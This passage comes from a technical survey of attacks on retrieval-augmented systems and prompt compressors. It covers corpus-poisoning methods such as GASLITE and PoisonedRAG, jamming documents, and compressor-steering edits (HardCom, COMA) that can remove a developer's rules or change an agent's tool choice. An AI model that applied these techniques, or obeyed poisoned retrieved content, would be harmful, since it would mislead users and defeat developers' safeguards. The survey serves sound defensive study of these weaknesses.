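L_MSE measures how far the altered embeddings have moved from the originals, and L_CE measures how much the recovered words differ from the original words. Minimising L keeps the embeddings close while changing the words. The cap λ, normally 5, stops the network from making the words ever stranger at the expense of similarity. The resulting document tells a reader nothing useful, but the retriever treats it much like a genuine one. The attacker needs a document to copy but does not need any questions.

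On NQ, the method took 128 seconds per document, compared with 588 for the accelerated HotFlip. Its average perplexity was 231, compared with 8,022, so its text was much more predictable to a language model. It reached the top ten less often than HotFlip on all six datasets, although Li, Lupart and colleagues describe their attack as comparably effective. On NQ, it did so for 49% of questions and HotFlip for 77%.

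### GASLITE

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, set out to measure how badly retrievers can fail. Each passage in their GASLITE attack opens with the message the attacker wants people to read, followed by a 100-token trigger that the search optimises. Like the faster HotFlip, the attack targets the average embedding of the sample questions.

The search averages the gradient over 50 variants of the trigger, each with one random token changed, because the gradient at a single point can be misleading. In each round it replaces tokens at up to 20 positions instead of one. It also checks that the tokens survive conversion to text and back, since the attacker publishes text and the retriever may split it into different tokens from the ones that scored well. According to Ben-Tov and Sharif, this mismatch is the main reason the attack of Zhong and colleagues sometimes did worse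 in their tests than repeating the user's question. Dropping any one of the three changes cut success by 5% to 16%.

The results for nine retrievers on the full MS MARCO collection depended heavily on what the attacker knew about the questions. When the attacker knew the exact question, one passage ranked first every time on all nine. The message without a trigger never reached the top ten.

In the more realistic case, the attacker knows the subject of the questions but not their wording, like a supplier who wants to appear whenever someone asks about laptops. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight subjects, such as Harry Potter, used half of the questions on each to prepare passages, and tested the passages on the other half. Ten passages, about one in every 880,000 in the collection, reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen questions on six of the nine retrievers. Against Contriever,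 one passage was enough for all of the unseen questions.

Attackers who targeted all questions at once did much worse. With 100 passages and a sample of 25,000 questions on all kinds of subjects, GASLITE got a passage into the top ten results for 5% to 20% of unseen questions on most models.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested whether a stronger search would do better by inserting the ideal embeddings directly, without finding text to produce them. In the tests on single subjects, GASLITE achieved most of what these embeddings did on every retriever. The differences between retrievers therefore come mainly from how each one arranges its embeddings, and only a little from the difficulty of finding suitable text.

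### Newer embedding models and models behind an interface

All of these searches need the retriever's gradients. Ben-Tov and Sharif consider this realistic because many applications use public models. MiniLM, one of the nine retrievers they first attacked, had more than 300 million downloads by February 2025. They also attacked newer retrievers, including the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding, which is built on a language model. It was about as easy to attack as the original nine were on average. Stella, with 1.5 billion parameters, was slightly harder to attack, but when the attacker knew the question, the attack still reached the top ten results every time.

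HotFlip passages prepared on a surrogate retriever seldom work against a different one. Zhong and colleagues saw success rates below 0.5% between similar models and no successes between different families. Li and colleagues tested transfer among seven retrievers, and most combinations had a 0.0% success rate. They suspect that the passages depend too closely on one model's gradients and token embeddings. The documents that Li, Lupart and colleagues generated transferred better than HotFlip's on most datasets, perhaps because they look more like ordinary text.

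An attacker who can send text to the target model doesn't need an attack that transfers from another model. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* attacked an embedding model through its public interface. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for optimising attack text, was tested against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small using random search, which tries changes and keeps those that help. The test used 61 questions about Harry Potter to prepare ten passages, added the passages to MS MARCO, and measured success on 62 others. Success rates were between 72% and 76% for both the OpenAI model and E5-base-v2, an open model attacked with GASLITE. The test covers a single subject, but it shows that keeping a model's parameters secret gives little protection when anyone can buy embeddings from it.

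### Why some retrievers resist better

Contriever is the easiest target in nearly every study, and embedding length seems to be part of the reason. In the attack without sample questions, Li and colleagues found that the Contriever embeddings of adversarial passages averaged 8.51 in length, against 1.69 for normal passages. If both embeddings were at the same angle to the question's embedding, the adversarial passage would score about five times higher. Under Dragon+, the average lengths were 70.87 and 65.65, an advantage of only 8%.

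Ben-Tov and Sharif found that retrievers using cosine similarity, which ignores embedding length, were less vulnerable than those using dot products. The choice of measure can't explain everything, because DPR and Dragon+ also use dot products, yet the attack without sample questions barely affected them. Ben-Tov and Sharif also found that susceptibility correlates with how concentrated a model's embeddings are within the space. With nine models, that correlation is worth investigating further but doesn't establish a cause.

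Ben-Tov and Sharif warn that Contriever, which researchers often use to test attacks, is unrepresentative of other retrievers. A high success rate against Contriever is therefore weak evidence that the attack would work on an application that uses a different retriever.

Multi-vector retrievers such as ColBERT keep one embedding for each token instead of one for the whole text. For each token in the question, ColBERT finds the best-matching token in the passage, then adds up these scores:

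sim(q, p) = Σ over i of max over j of (q_i · p_j).

In a multi-vector retriever, one replaced token can improve only the matches it takes part in, so the search is harder. Zhong and colleagues reached 11.5% of NQ questions with 50 passages of 50 tokens each, and 20.1% with 50 passages of 250 tokens. The higher figure is far below the 99.4% for Contriever but about the same as the 18.8% they measured for DPR trained only on NQ, so having several vectors protected the retriever less than the comparison with Contriever alone suggests.

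Lexical retrievers match words, not embeddings. BM25, the standard one, gives more weight to rare words and limits the benefit of repetition. With a common setting, and ignoring the adjustment for passage length, a word that appears f times contributes its rarity weight multiplied by 2.2f/(f + 1.2). One appearance gives a factor of 1, and fifty give only 2.15. When Zhong and colleagues optimised 50 passages against BM25, the search produced passages that repeated one common word, and none reached the top 20 for any question. Passages made for Contriever also had a 0% success rate against BM25.

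This protects BM25 against a single passage written to match many differently worded questions. It should do little to stop an attacker who knows the question, because copying the question's words into a passage raises its BM25 score.

Many applications use hybrid search, which combines a lexical score with an embedding score. Suppose both run from 0 to 1 and the application averages them. A string of odd tokens might score 1.0 on embeddings but 0.1 on words, and its average of 0.55 would rank below a genuine passage that scores 0.8 and 0.7, for an average of 0.75. An attacker who expects this can optimise for both scores together. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) includes a joint attack adapted from the jailbreak method GCG. The attack was tested in 25 trials, five in each of five scenarios, which gives only a rough idea of its success rate.

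### Being retrieved and changing the answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means having a language model answer from retrieved documents. PoisonedRAG, an attack on such systems by Zou and colleagues, states two conditions for success. The retrieval condition requires the retriever to return the attacker's passage for the target question. The generation condition requires the backend model to give the attacker's chosen answer when it reads that passage. Only the retrieval condition concerns the retriever. In terms of probability,

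P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(chosen answer, given retrieval).

If the retriever returns the attacker's passage 90% of the time and the model then gives the wrong answer half the time, the attack succeeds in 45% of cases. Readers can't tell from that figure alone whether the other attacks failed because the retriever didn't return the passage or because the model didn't give the wrong answer.

PoisonedRAG builds each poisoned passage in two parts. The first part gets the passage retrieved. In the black-box version it is the target question itself, and in the white-box version the attacker optimises it with HotFlip. The second part is text written by a language model to support the false answer. It reads like evidence and contains no instruction that the backend model could refuse.

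*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test. The attacker adds five documents for each question, all supporting the same false answer, and the retriever, Contriever, returns five. If the attacker's documents all rank highest, the model reads no genuine ones. The test uses an easily misled retriever and gives the attacker enough documents to fill the context.

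Su and colleagues' results show that an attack can meet the retrieval condition and still fail the generation condition. They added their improved search to the white-box version of PoisonedRAG and tested it with seven backend models. On NQ, success with GPT-4 rose only from 96% to 97%, so a better retrieval attack has little left to add. With the improved search, success ranged from 68% with Vicuna-33B to 97% with GPT-4. The retriever returns the same documents whichever model reads them, so this spread reflects the generation condition. GPT-4, the stronger model, adopted the false answer more often, perhaps because it follows its sources more faithfully.

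An attacker may also want to stop the system from answering. *Machine Against the RAG* describes jamming, in which one added document makes the system refuse a particular question, for example by replying that it lacks the information or that an answer might be unsafe. This "blocker" document also has two parts. The first is a copy of the question, which gets the document retrieved, and the second causes the refusal.

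To make the model refuse, the attacker can write an instruction to refuse, which is ordinary prompt injection, or search for tokens that have the same effect. The search replaces tokens, sends the question to the system and keeps changes that bring the reply closer to the desired refusal. The attacker needs no access to the parameters of the retriever or the backend model.

Jamming needs both conditions because one document takes only one of the k places. If k is 5, four genuine passages may remain, and any of them could contain the answer, so the blocker must make the model refuse despite that evidence. An attacker with five high-ranking passages could instead work entirely through the retriever, pushing out all the genuine passages and leaving even a perfectly trained model with nothing to answer from.

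### Chunking and rerankers

The usual tests leave out two steps that many applications include. Applications often split documents into shorter pieces, called chunks, and compute an embedding for each. After retrieval, a reranker may reorder the best candidates and pass on only the top few. Rerankers are typically cross-encoders, which take the question and a passage together as input and return one score. This score measures relevance more accurately than a dot product can, but the cross-encoder must run once for every question-passage pair, so applications use it only on passages the retriever has already picked.

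*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) added both steps and repeated several attacks. An attack succeeded if the backend model gave the attacker's answer. The table shows results on NQ with GPT-4o.

| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 88.20% | 13.25% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90.17% | 15.13% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.33% | 32.16% |
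| CRCP, by Nie and colleagues | 92.81% | 92.19% |

Chunking can separate the part of a document that attracts the retriever from the part that contains the false answer. Nie and colleagues measure this effect by dividing the best chunk's score by the whole document's score. With 128-character chunks, the median ratio for PoisonedRAG was 0.319. They estimate that a chunk needs a ratio of about 0.70 to get through reranking reliably.

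The CRCP attack accounts for both chunking and reranking. A language model first writes a plausible passage that answers the question falsely. The attacker then replaces tokens to raise a weighted sum of the retriever's score, the reranker's score and a measure of coherence, minus a penalty if the retriever's score changes when the chunk boundaries move. The aim is for every chunk to contain the question's subject and the false answer, and the median ratio at 128 characters rose to 0.807. Rerankers give high scores to passages that answer the question clearly, so a false passage can also rank highly.

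When Nie and colleagues optimised only the retriever's score, the attack's success rate fell to 14.2%. It was 55.8% without the reranker's score and 43.4% without the coherence measure. They call the reranker's score the most important single part, but by these figures removing the coherence measure lowered success more.

The experiment has three weaknesses. The comparison in the table adds chunking and reranking together, so it can't show how much protection each provides. In the main tests, the attacker has surrogate models from the same architecture family as the target's models. The scoring is also loose. In the retriever-only test of PoisonedRAG, 88.20% of answers counted as successful attacks and 32.60% as correct. If both figures cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the answers counted as both.

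Transfer tests by Li, Lupart and colleagues also suggest that some rerankers protect better than others. They prepared documents to mislead the retriever SimLM and tested them on four other ranking models. SimLM's own reranker and ColBERTv2 were almost always easier to mislead than DPR. RankLLaMA, which is built on a larger language model, also resisted fairly well. A reranker related to the retriever may share some of its weaknesses, although ColBERTv2 is unrelated to SimLM and did no better than SimLM's reranker.

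CRCP's success rate also depends on how the application splits documents into chunks. The attack succeeded roughly 80% to 86% of the time when the application cut documents into 128-character chunks before computing embeddings. This fell to 70% to 77% with late chunking, in which the embedding model processes the whole document before the application divides the result. Each chunk's embedding then also reflects the surrounding text, which dilutes the effect of the text the attacker optimised. With 512-character chunks, late chunking made almost no difference, and CRCP succeeded about 90% of the time with either method.

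## Compressors that delete tokens

Even when a retriever returns the right passage, a compressor may delete the words that state the fact the backend model needs, and the model can then miss it. The best-known hard compressors delete predictable tokens, and anyone who writes part of the text can influence how predictable a token seems.

### Scoring tokens by predictability

Li, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models*, introduced a compressor called Selective Context. It measures each token's self-information in bits:

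I(x_t) = −log₂ P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

P is the probability the small model assigns to token x_t given the tokens before it. A token with probability 1/2 has 1 bit of self-information, and one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. A single token's perplexity is 1/P, so ranking tokens by self-information gives the same order as ranking them by perplexity.

Deleting single tokens tends to leave disjointed text, so Selective Context can also treat phrases or sentences as units. Phrases worked best in tests by Li, Dong and colleagues. The method adds up the self-information of the tokens in each unit, ranks the units, and keeps those at or above a chosen percentile. With the percentile set at 50, it drops about half of the units but not necessarily half of the tokens, and in one of their examples 57.2% of the tokens remained.

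Selective Context scores each sentence separately because language models give lower self-information to text that comes later in a passage. An edit can therefore change scores only within its own sentence. But the cutoff for deletion is a percentile of scores across the whole context, so raising the scores in one sentence can cause a word in another to be deleted.

### A ten-token example

Suppose a supplier's page contains the sentence "This laptop runs all day without needing a wall charger", and the compressor can keep only five of its ten words. Each word counts as one token. The probabilities behind these scores are invented.

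| Token | Bits, original | Kept? | Bits, one word misspelt | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This | 2 | No | 2 | No |
| laptop | 6 | Yes | 6 | Yes |
| runs | 5 | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| all | 2 | No | 2 | No |
| day | 1 | No | 1 | No |
| without | 3 | Yes | 3 | No |
| needing / neding | 2 | No | 9 | Yes |
| a | 1 | No | 1 | No |
| wall | 7 | Yes | 7 | Yes |
| charger | 4 | Yes | 4 | Yes |

The compressor turns the original sentence into "laptop runs without wall charger", which preserves the main point. A rival then drops one letter from "needing". The small model's probability for that word falls from 1/4 to 1/512, so the word's score rises from 2 bits to 9. The misspelt word replaces "without" among the five words kept, and the backend model reads "laptop runs neding wall charger", which means the opposite of the original.

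Both a person and the backend model would recognize the typing error and understand the full sentence correctly. The damage occurs only because the compressor keeps a fixed number of tokens. In a real model, the misspelling would also change the probabilities of the words after it, but the table omits this for simplicity.

Scoring phrases doesn't necessarily prevent this. If the compressor merges "This laptop" into one unit of 8 bits and "a wall charger" into another of 12, the sentence has seven units. With the percentile at 50, Selective Context keeps four of them and produces "This laptop runs without a wall charger". After the misspelling, it produces "This laptop runs neding a wall charger".

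### How LLMLingua divides the budget

LLMLingua also keeps the less predictable tokens, but Microsoft's researchers added a step that gives different parts of the prompt different retention rates. They divide the prompt into instructions, the question, and demonstrations, which are worked examples for the model to imitate. In their experiments, instructions had a preset rate of 0.85 and questions a rate of 0.9. Demonstrations got whatever was left:

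τ_dem = (τL − τ_ins L_ins − τ_que L_que) / L_dem.

Here τ is the retention rate for the whole prompt, L is its length in tokens, and the subscripts mark the three parts. Suppose the purchasing assistant sends its whole prompt through the compressor, with the supplier descriptions as the demonstrations. The instructions have 400 tokens, the question has 20 and the descriptions have 6,000. At an overall rate of 0.5, the compressor may keep 3,210 tokens. It keeps 340 tokens of the instructions and 18 of the question, which leaves 2,852 for the descriptions, a rate of 47.5%.

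LLMLingua can drop whole demonstrations before it deletes single tokens. It ranks them by perplexity, highest first, and accepts them until they reach about twice their token budget. At an overall rate of 0.1, the 20 descriptions of 300 tokens each have a budget of 284 tokens, so the limit for this step is 568 tokens, enough for one or two descriptions. A supplier who writes in an unusual way could have its description chosen ahead of its rivals' plainly written ones, which would be dropped entirely.

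LLMLingua then cuts the remaining text into segments of 100 tokens and sets a perplexity threshold for each. When the small model scores a segment, it also reads the compressed version of the earlier segments, so an edit near the start of the prompt can affect which tokens are kept later. Because each segment has its own threshold, whether a token is kept should depend mostly on the other tokens in its segment. A supplier who edits a 300-token product description mainly changes which words of that description are kept. Selective Context, by contrast, ranks all the text together.

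Kummer (2026) reports in *Prompt Compression in the Wild* that LLMLingua's GPT-2 scorer has 124 million parameters and that the text encoder under LLMLingua-2's classifier has 110 or 355 million. LLMLingua-2 doesn't score words by perplexity, so an attacker who raises a word's perplexity can't be sure that LLMLingua-2 will keep it.

### How HardCom chooses its edits

HardCom is the part of CompressionAttack that targets hard compressors. Liu and colleagues test it on Selective Context and LLMLingua with two kinds of task. In product recommendation, the attacker tries to promote a chosen product or demote the model's favourite. In question answering, the attacker edits the background passage so that the compressor removes the answer.

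The attack ranks the words of the text by their perplexity under a surrogate, then edits selected words until their perplexity crosses a threshold. If the compressor keeps k tokens, the threshold is PPL_k, the perplexity of the k-th most surprising token in the original text. Promoting a word w requires PPL(w) > PPL_k + γ, where γ is a safety margin, and degrading it requires PPL(w) < PPL_k.

In the ten-token example, k is 5 and the fifth most surprising token is "without", at 3 bits, or a perplexity of 8. With a margin of 2, a promoted word needs a perplexity above 10, and a degraded word needs one below 8. The paper's search formula minimises perplexity in both cases, which suits degradation but works against promotion. The search presumably maximises perplexity instead when the attacker wants a word to survive.

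HardCom makes its edits at one of three levels for each set of texts:

- Token-level edits introduce typing errors, lookalike characters, or spaces that change how the compressor splits a word into tokens.
- Word-level edits substitute synonyms, add punctuation, or insert connecting words such as "however".
- Target-level edits change the adjectives and adverbs around a product's selling points, which GPT-5 identifies beforehand. The attack uses these only for recommendations.

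A typing error promotes a word by making it more surprising. Degradation is less direct, but one way may be to split a word into several pieces. Once the small model has seen the first piece, it may easily predict the rest, so the compressor deletes them and leaves a fragment that is meaningless to the backend model. An edit can also make the compressor delete a neighbouring word, as in the ten-token example.

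The attacker must keep the edited text C′ close to the original C. For token-level edits, Liu and colleagues measure closeness as

Stealth(C′, C) = λ × (1 − d / n) + (1 − λ) × cos(C′, C),

where d is the number of character edits, n is the length of the longer version, cos is the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Word-level edits replace the first term with a measure of similarity in meaning. The attack rejects any candidate with a score below a limit δ. Dropping one letter from the 55-character laptop sentence gives a first term of 1 − 1/55 = 0.98. If the cosine is 0.96 and λ is 0.5, the score is 0.97.

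The attack weakens under a stricter limit but still succeeds in most cases. With no limit, HardCom succeeded in 79% of promotion cases, 98% of degradation cases and 83% of question-answering cases. With δ at 0.95, the figures were 69%, 96% and 62%.

Some edits were not subtle. Successful word-level promotions had an average stealth score of only 0.667, and published examples include stray quotation marks next to words, "hardware" changed to "madware", and "revenue" replaced by a slang word for money. But the score compares the edited text with the original, which an ordinary reader of a supplier's page has never seen, and the detectors Liu and colleagues tried caught few of the edits.

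To use the threshold, the attacker also has to know a good deal about the prompt, because PPL_k depends on all the text being compressed and on how many tokens the compressor keeps. A supplier can read its rivals' public pages, but it doesn't usually know which ones the retriever will return or which compression rate the developer has set. It would have to guess both, or choose a margin large enough to cover the uncertainty.

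### Success rates

For the main test of recommendations, Liu and colleagues assembled 200 sets of five descriptions, half about products and half about tools for agents. GPT-5 wrote the descriptions, each more than 300 words long, based on real ones from websites. The backend model, Llama-3.1-8B, then answered a general question such as which item was best. To test question answering, they used SQuAD, a public dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages.

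| Test | Selective Context | LLMLingua |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, no attack | 24% | 19% |
| Promotion, token-level | 65% | 63% |
| Promotion, word-level | 70% | 69% |
| Promotion, target-level | 69% | 69% |
| Degradation, token-level | 95% | 92% |
| Degradation, word-level | 98% | 96% |
| Degradation, target-level | 98% | 98% |
| Question answering, no attack | 16% | 13% |
| Question answering, token-level | 73% | 55% |
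| Question answering, word-level | 80% | 62% |

The average ASR is 82% for recommendations and 68% for question answering, compared with 22% and 15% without an attack. The paper's abstract gives averages of 82% and 87% for the two tasks, but the 87% comes from SoftCom, a separate attack on soft compressors.

The 82% combines two tasks of very different difficulty. Promotion succeeded 68% of the time on average and degradation 96%. Degradation counts as a success whenever the model picks any product other than its original choice. If an edit scrambled the text and the model chose among the five products at random, degradation would still succeed 80% of the time, but promotion only 20%. The 68% for promotion is therefore stronger evidence than the 96% for degradation that an attacker can control the outcome.

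Comparing promotion with the no-attack rate is harder because the 22% isn't divided between the two goals. Liu and colleagues attribute it to compression itself, which can drop important text and change the model's choice. If those changes were spread evenly over the other four products, each would gain about 5.5% of the recommendations. Promotion would then have raised the attacker's share by more than 60 percentage points, rather than the 46 points found by subtracting 22%.

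The general question may also have made the attack easier. When a user asks only which product is best, the model may have a weak preference that a few missing words can reverse. If the user asks which laptop runs longest on one charge, the answer depends on a particular number, which an attacker would have to remove or distort.

### Larger and newer backend models

Liu and colleagues repeated the tests with five other backend models. The table averages the results over both compressors and every edit level they tried.

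| Backend model | Question answering | Promotion | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 77% | 79% | 97% |
| Mistral-2-7B | 75% | 78% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 68% | 96% |
| Llama-3-70B | 66% | 61% | 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45% | 54% | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 53% | 93% |

The paper's text says that success rates are below 50% for larger models such as Llama-3-70B and Qwen3-32B, but in its tables the lowest rate for Llama-3-70B in any condition is 52%. The tables also give little support to the idea that size protects a model. Qwen3-14B has a fifth as many parameters as Llama-3-70B but gave far fewer wrong answers, so the model family, or the quality of its training, seems to matter more.

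Even the link between model and vulnerability is uncertain for question answering, because the paper gives no-attack error rates only for Llama-3.1-8B. A weaker model gets more questions wrong even without an attack. If Llama-2-7B failed on 30% of the clean compressed passages and Qwen3-32B on 10%, the attack would have added 47 percentage points to Llama-2-7B's error rate and 30 to Qwen3-32B's, a smaller gap than the table suggests.

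All six models have public parameters, and none has more than 70 billion. GPT-5 was the backend model only in a case study, and the results don't include a success rate for it.

### Did the compressor cause the change?

The paper's central claim is that the edits work by changing what the compressor deletes. The main experiments do not include the direct test of this claim, which is to run the backend model on the edited text without the compressor.

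This matters most for target-level edits, which add favourable or unfavourable adjectives next to a product's features. A description that calls a battery "superb" could lead a model to recommend the laptop even without a compressor. Synonyms and connecting words such as "notably" could also influence the model directly, though probably less.

One comparison gives indirect evidence that the compressor is the weak point for token-level edits. Changing characters at random within the target words succeeded in 34% of recommendation cases and 17% of question-answering cases, only 12 and 2 percentage points above the rates without an attack. Spelling errors alone therefore had little effect, provided that the random attack made about as many of them as HardCom. Choosing edits by their effect on perplexity made a large difference.

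The evidence for word-level promotion is less clear. Liu and colleagues also measured how well the words left after compression matched the words the attacker wanted to keep, using an F1 score that runs from 0 to 1. With Selective Context, the score was 0.65 for token-level promotion and 0.49 for word-level promotion, yet word-level promotion succeeded slightly more often. Either the word-level edits affected the backend model directly, or the F1 score did not count synonyms as matches for the original words.

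The other attacks compared with HardCom were prompt injections, and none exceeded 39% on recommendations or 22% on question answering. JudgeDeceiver, which optimises a string to make a language model select the attacker's text, reached only 24% and 16%. Its string was prepared for a model that receives the whole string. These results are stronger evidence that injections survive compression poorly than that HardCom is a strong attack.

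### Cursor, Cline and Ollama

Three case studies apply the attack to working agents, with LLMLingua as the compressor.

In one case, a user asks a coding agent to write a program that detects pedestrians in images, and the agent must choose an image-recognition model. Liu and colleagues made five small edits to the description of a Google model. GPT-5 chose that model before the edits and a Facebook model afterwards, in two agents, Cursor and Cline.

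Cursor is a closed commercial product, so Liu and colleagues ran the compressor on their own server and connected Cursor to it. The test therefore shows what could happen to a user who adds such a compressor, not a weakness in Cursor as sold. For Cline, whose code is public, they used a prompt-compression integration that they attribute to LangChain.

This is a degradation attack, but someone who publishes a tool on a public platform can normally write only that tool's description. To edit another tool's description, an attacker would need a platform that accepts edits from outsiders, or access to the publisher's account.

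The other two case studies use Ollama, a program for running language models on a personal computer, with DeepSeek-R1 as the backend model. In one, a user pastes in profiles of five US presidential candidates and asks which is best. Six edits to Kamala Harris's profile changed the recommendation from Harris to Donald Trump. In the other, edits to a description of Nvidia changed a stock recommendation from Apple to Nvidia. In this case the attacker promotes its own target, so it needs to control only the text about that target.

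In both Ollama cases, the system prompt told the model to use only the information the user supplied. This stopped the model from filling gaps with its general knowledge, which surely covers Harris and Apple. An application that allowed that knowledge might be harder to mislead about famous people and companies, but not about an obscure supplier's laptop.

The case studies confirm that the attack can work in a complete agent with a long prompt, but each reports one successful change and no success rate.

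### Adversarial information loss and COMA

Liu and colleagues first posted their paper in October 2025, and the results above come from the third version, posted that November. *When Compression Becomes an Attack Surface*, their later account of this work, defines adversarial information loss as the distortion in the backend model's output that an adversary causes by steering the compressor, beyond what ordinary compression causes.

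One way to write this is

AIL = D(x + Δ) − D(x),

where D(x) measures how much worse the model's output is when it reads the compressed version of x instead of the full original, and Δ is the attacker's edit. In the question-answering test, compression alone led to wrong answers 15% of the time and the attack raised this to 68%. If the error rate serves as D, the adversarial information loss is 53 percentage points.

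That subtraction removes the effect of ordinary compression, but not any direct effect of the edits on the backend model. Separating the two takes four runs. Suppose the model gives these shares of wrong answers (the figures are invented):

| | Full text | Compressed text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 15% |
| Edited | 20% | 68% |

The edits add 10 percentage points when the model reads the full text and 53 when it reads the compressed text, so 43 points of the increase depend on the compressor. If an evaluation leaves out the bottom-left cell, readers can't tell whether the compressor-dependent part is 43 points, 53 or much lower.

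According to Liu and colleagues, the weakness arises because trusted and untrusted text share one compression budget. Suppose a compressor ranks the developer's rule "Orders above $1,000 need a manager's approval" together with 6,000 tokens of supplier text, and keeps the 3,000 most surprising tokens. If the tokens of "manager's approval" rank between 2,980 and 2,990, an attacker can push them out without changing the rule, by making about 20 more supplier tokens surprising enough to outrank them.

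Whether the budget is shared depends on how the developer sets up the compressor. LLMLingua uses a separate rate of 0.85 for instructions, which keeps an outsider's text from competing directly with the rule. But any budget the demonstrations leave unused goes to the instructions and the question, so the amount of outside text can still affect how much of the instructions survives.

Labelling the parts of a prompt correctly is also hard in an agent. According to Liu and colleagues, Cursor and Cline put the descriptions of all available tools into the system prompt. If the compressor treats the whole system prompt as instructions, tool descriptions written by outside publishers get the same protection as the developer's rules and compete with them for space.

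The later paper's attack, COMA, relies on transfer from surrogates. It had an average ASR of 71% across three tasks and six compressors, compared with 21% for the strongest baseline. Liu and colleagues also report that it transferred to two case studies with real agents. Testing six compressors instead of two makes it less likely that the weakness is specific to one design.

Two of the tasks, tool selection and question answering, resemble the earlier tests. The third, system prompt corruption, concerns safety more directly because the attacker tries to remove the developer's rules by editing only untrusted text. In experiments by Ying, Wu and colleagues, agents broke most of the restrictions that were no longer in their context, which suggests that a successful attack would be serious.

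The 71% average doesn't show how often COMA succeeded at this, since rates of 95%, 95% and 23% would produce the same average as three rates of 71%. An online index of benchmark results for the paper by Liu and colleagues lists success rates of 98% for tool selection, 80% for question answering and 0% for system prompt corruption. It doesn't identify the attacks, so the 0% could be the result for COMA or for a baseline. Public evidence that edits to outside text can strip out safety rules is therefore much weaker than evidence that they can change which tool an agent picks.

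### What compression costs without an attacker

The developers of these compressors tested how much quality was lost mainly on summaries, questions and conversations. When Selective Context removed half of the content, a standard measure of similarity between the new answers and those from the full text fell by only 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li, Dong and colleagues also compared it with deleting text at random, using BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two answers share. With half of the content removed, Selective Context scored 0.350 and random deletion 0.283. With 80% removed, the scores were 0.160 and 0.156, so choosing tokens by predictability was hardly better than choosing at random.

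*Lost in Compression*, an audit of learned token-deleting compressors in ten languages, found that those trained on English data damage text in other languages more than English text. Most other languages need 1.3 to 1.8 times as many tokens as English for the same content, so their speakers would benefit most from effective compression.

Agents are even more demanding because they must call tools by their exact names and in an exact format. In May 2026, *AGORA* (2026) observed that nobody had systematically tested token-deleting compressors on agents. Three months later, *Control Under Compression* (Hou and Yang, 2026) introduced CompressAgent, a benchmark of 15,525 runs with no attacker. Hou and Yang compressed the standing instructions of nine agents, including the tool descriptions, company policies and rules for recovering from errors. The agents then attempted 225 tasks, such as handling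 refunds, arranging meetings and restocking an inventory, and a program checked whether each agent reached the right result without breaking a rule.

With the full instructions, agents succeeded in 93.8% of runs. The table shows success rates after compression.

| Share of instructions kept | Whole sections | Selected rules | Rewriting by a model | Cutting off the end | LLMLingua |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
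| 75% | 92.4% | 80.4% | 92.7% | 55.4% | Not tested |
| 50% | 67.9% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 22.1% | 10.0% |
| 35% | 47.0% | 39.0% | 19.9% | 16.6% | Not tested |
| 25% | 20.4% | 21.2% | 16.7% | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 2.4% | 9.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

"Whole sections" keeps or drops complete sections of the instructions according to fixed priorities. "Selected rules" extracts individual rules and keeps the most important ones that fit, plus any rules they depend on. At a rate of 50%, LLMLingua had a lower success rate than cutting off the second half of the instructions.

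LLMLingua's compressed instructions averaged 607 tokens at the 50% setting. Keeping whole sections at the 35% setting left about 503 tokens, yet agents succeeded almost five times as often, so the number of tokens doesn't explain the difference. Nearly half of LLMLingua's runs at 50% failed because the agent's reply didn't follow the required format, and another 41.1% failed when the agent used a tool. At 25%, every run failed because of formatting.

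Perplexity is a poor measure of which tokens an agent needs. A tool's name is easy to predict after its first appearance, and so are the brackets and quotation marks of a fixed reply format. A rule that deletes predictable tokens will tend to delete these, even though the agent must reproduce them exactly. None of LLMLingua's compressed instructions, at any of the three compression rates, kept all the names and other identifiers on Hou and Yang's list.

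Hou and Yang tested LLMLingua under difficult conditions. They used the GPT-2 scoring model, accepted LLMLingua's first output without repairs, and ran it with two backend models instead of three. They gave it only the complete instructions and a target length. Their lightest setting for LLMLingua kept 50% of the tokens, well below the 85% that Microsoft's researchers set for instructions. LLMLingua might have done much better at 85%, or with a larger scoring model.

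Results also varied between agents. At 35%, selecting rules beat rewriting by 84 percentage points for an agent that handles technical incidents, but lost by 23 points for one that delegates access rights. With only nine agents, Hou and Yang found no general advantage for selecting rules over rewriting in their planned statistical tests. They advise developers to test each agent separately instead of copying a compression rate that worked elsewhere.

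Rewriting the agents' instructions to 75% of their length cut the cost of each run by 19.2% and lowered the success rate by about one percentage point. The median run time rose from 4.21 seconds to 5.03.

These failure rates make it harder to measure attacks on an agent's instructions. At 50%, nine out of ten LLMLingua runs fail even when no one has tampered with the text, so an attack with a reported ASR of 90% may have had no effect. A developer who tests the agent would notice these failures and compress the instructions less or not at all. Retrieved documents tolerate heavier compression, so developers are more likely to keep compressing them. Outsiders also write these documents more often than any other part of the prompt.

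## Compressors that work on vectors and image tokens

A soft compressor replaces text with learned vectors that the backend model takes as input, so an attacker has no words to promote or delete. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, also turn pictures into vectors, and many discard most of those vectors to save time. Attacks on either kind of compression work by changing numbers.

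### Two designs for soft compression

Liu and colleagues tested their attack on two soft compressors, ICAE and AutoCompressors. ICAE has a separate encoder network that turns the text into vectors for the backend model. In AutoCompressors, the backend model itself produces vectors that summarise the text, then uses them when it answers.

Liu and colleagues give compression ratios from 4 to 480 for these two methods and two related ones. At a ratio of 30, a 300-token product description becomes ten vectors.

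A language model normally looks up each token's embedding in a fixed table with one row per token. A compressor's learned vectors don't have to match any row, so each can represent much more than one word. But only a model trained to read these vectors can use them, and a developer can't send them to a commercial service that accepts only text. The output of a hard compressor such as LLMLingua, by contrast, works with any language model.

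### Steering the compressed vector

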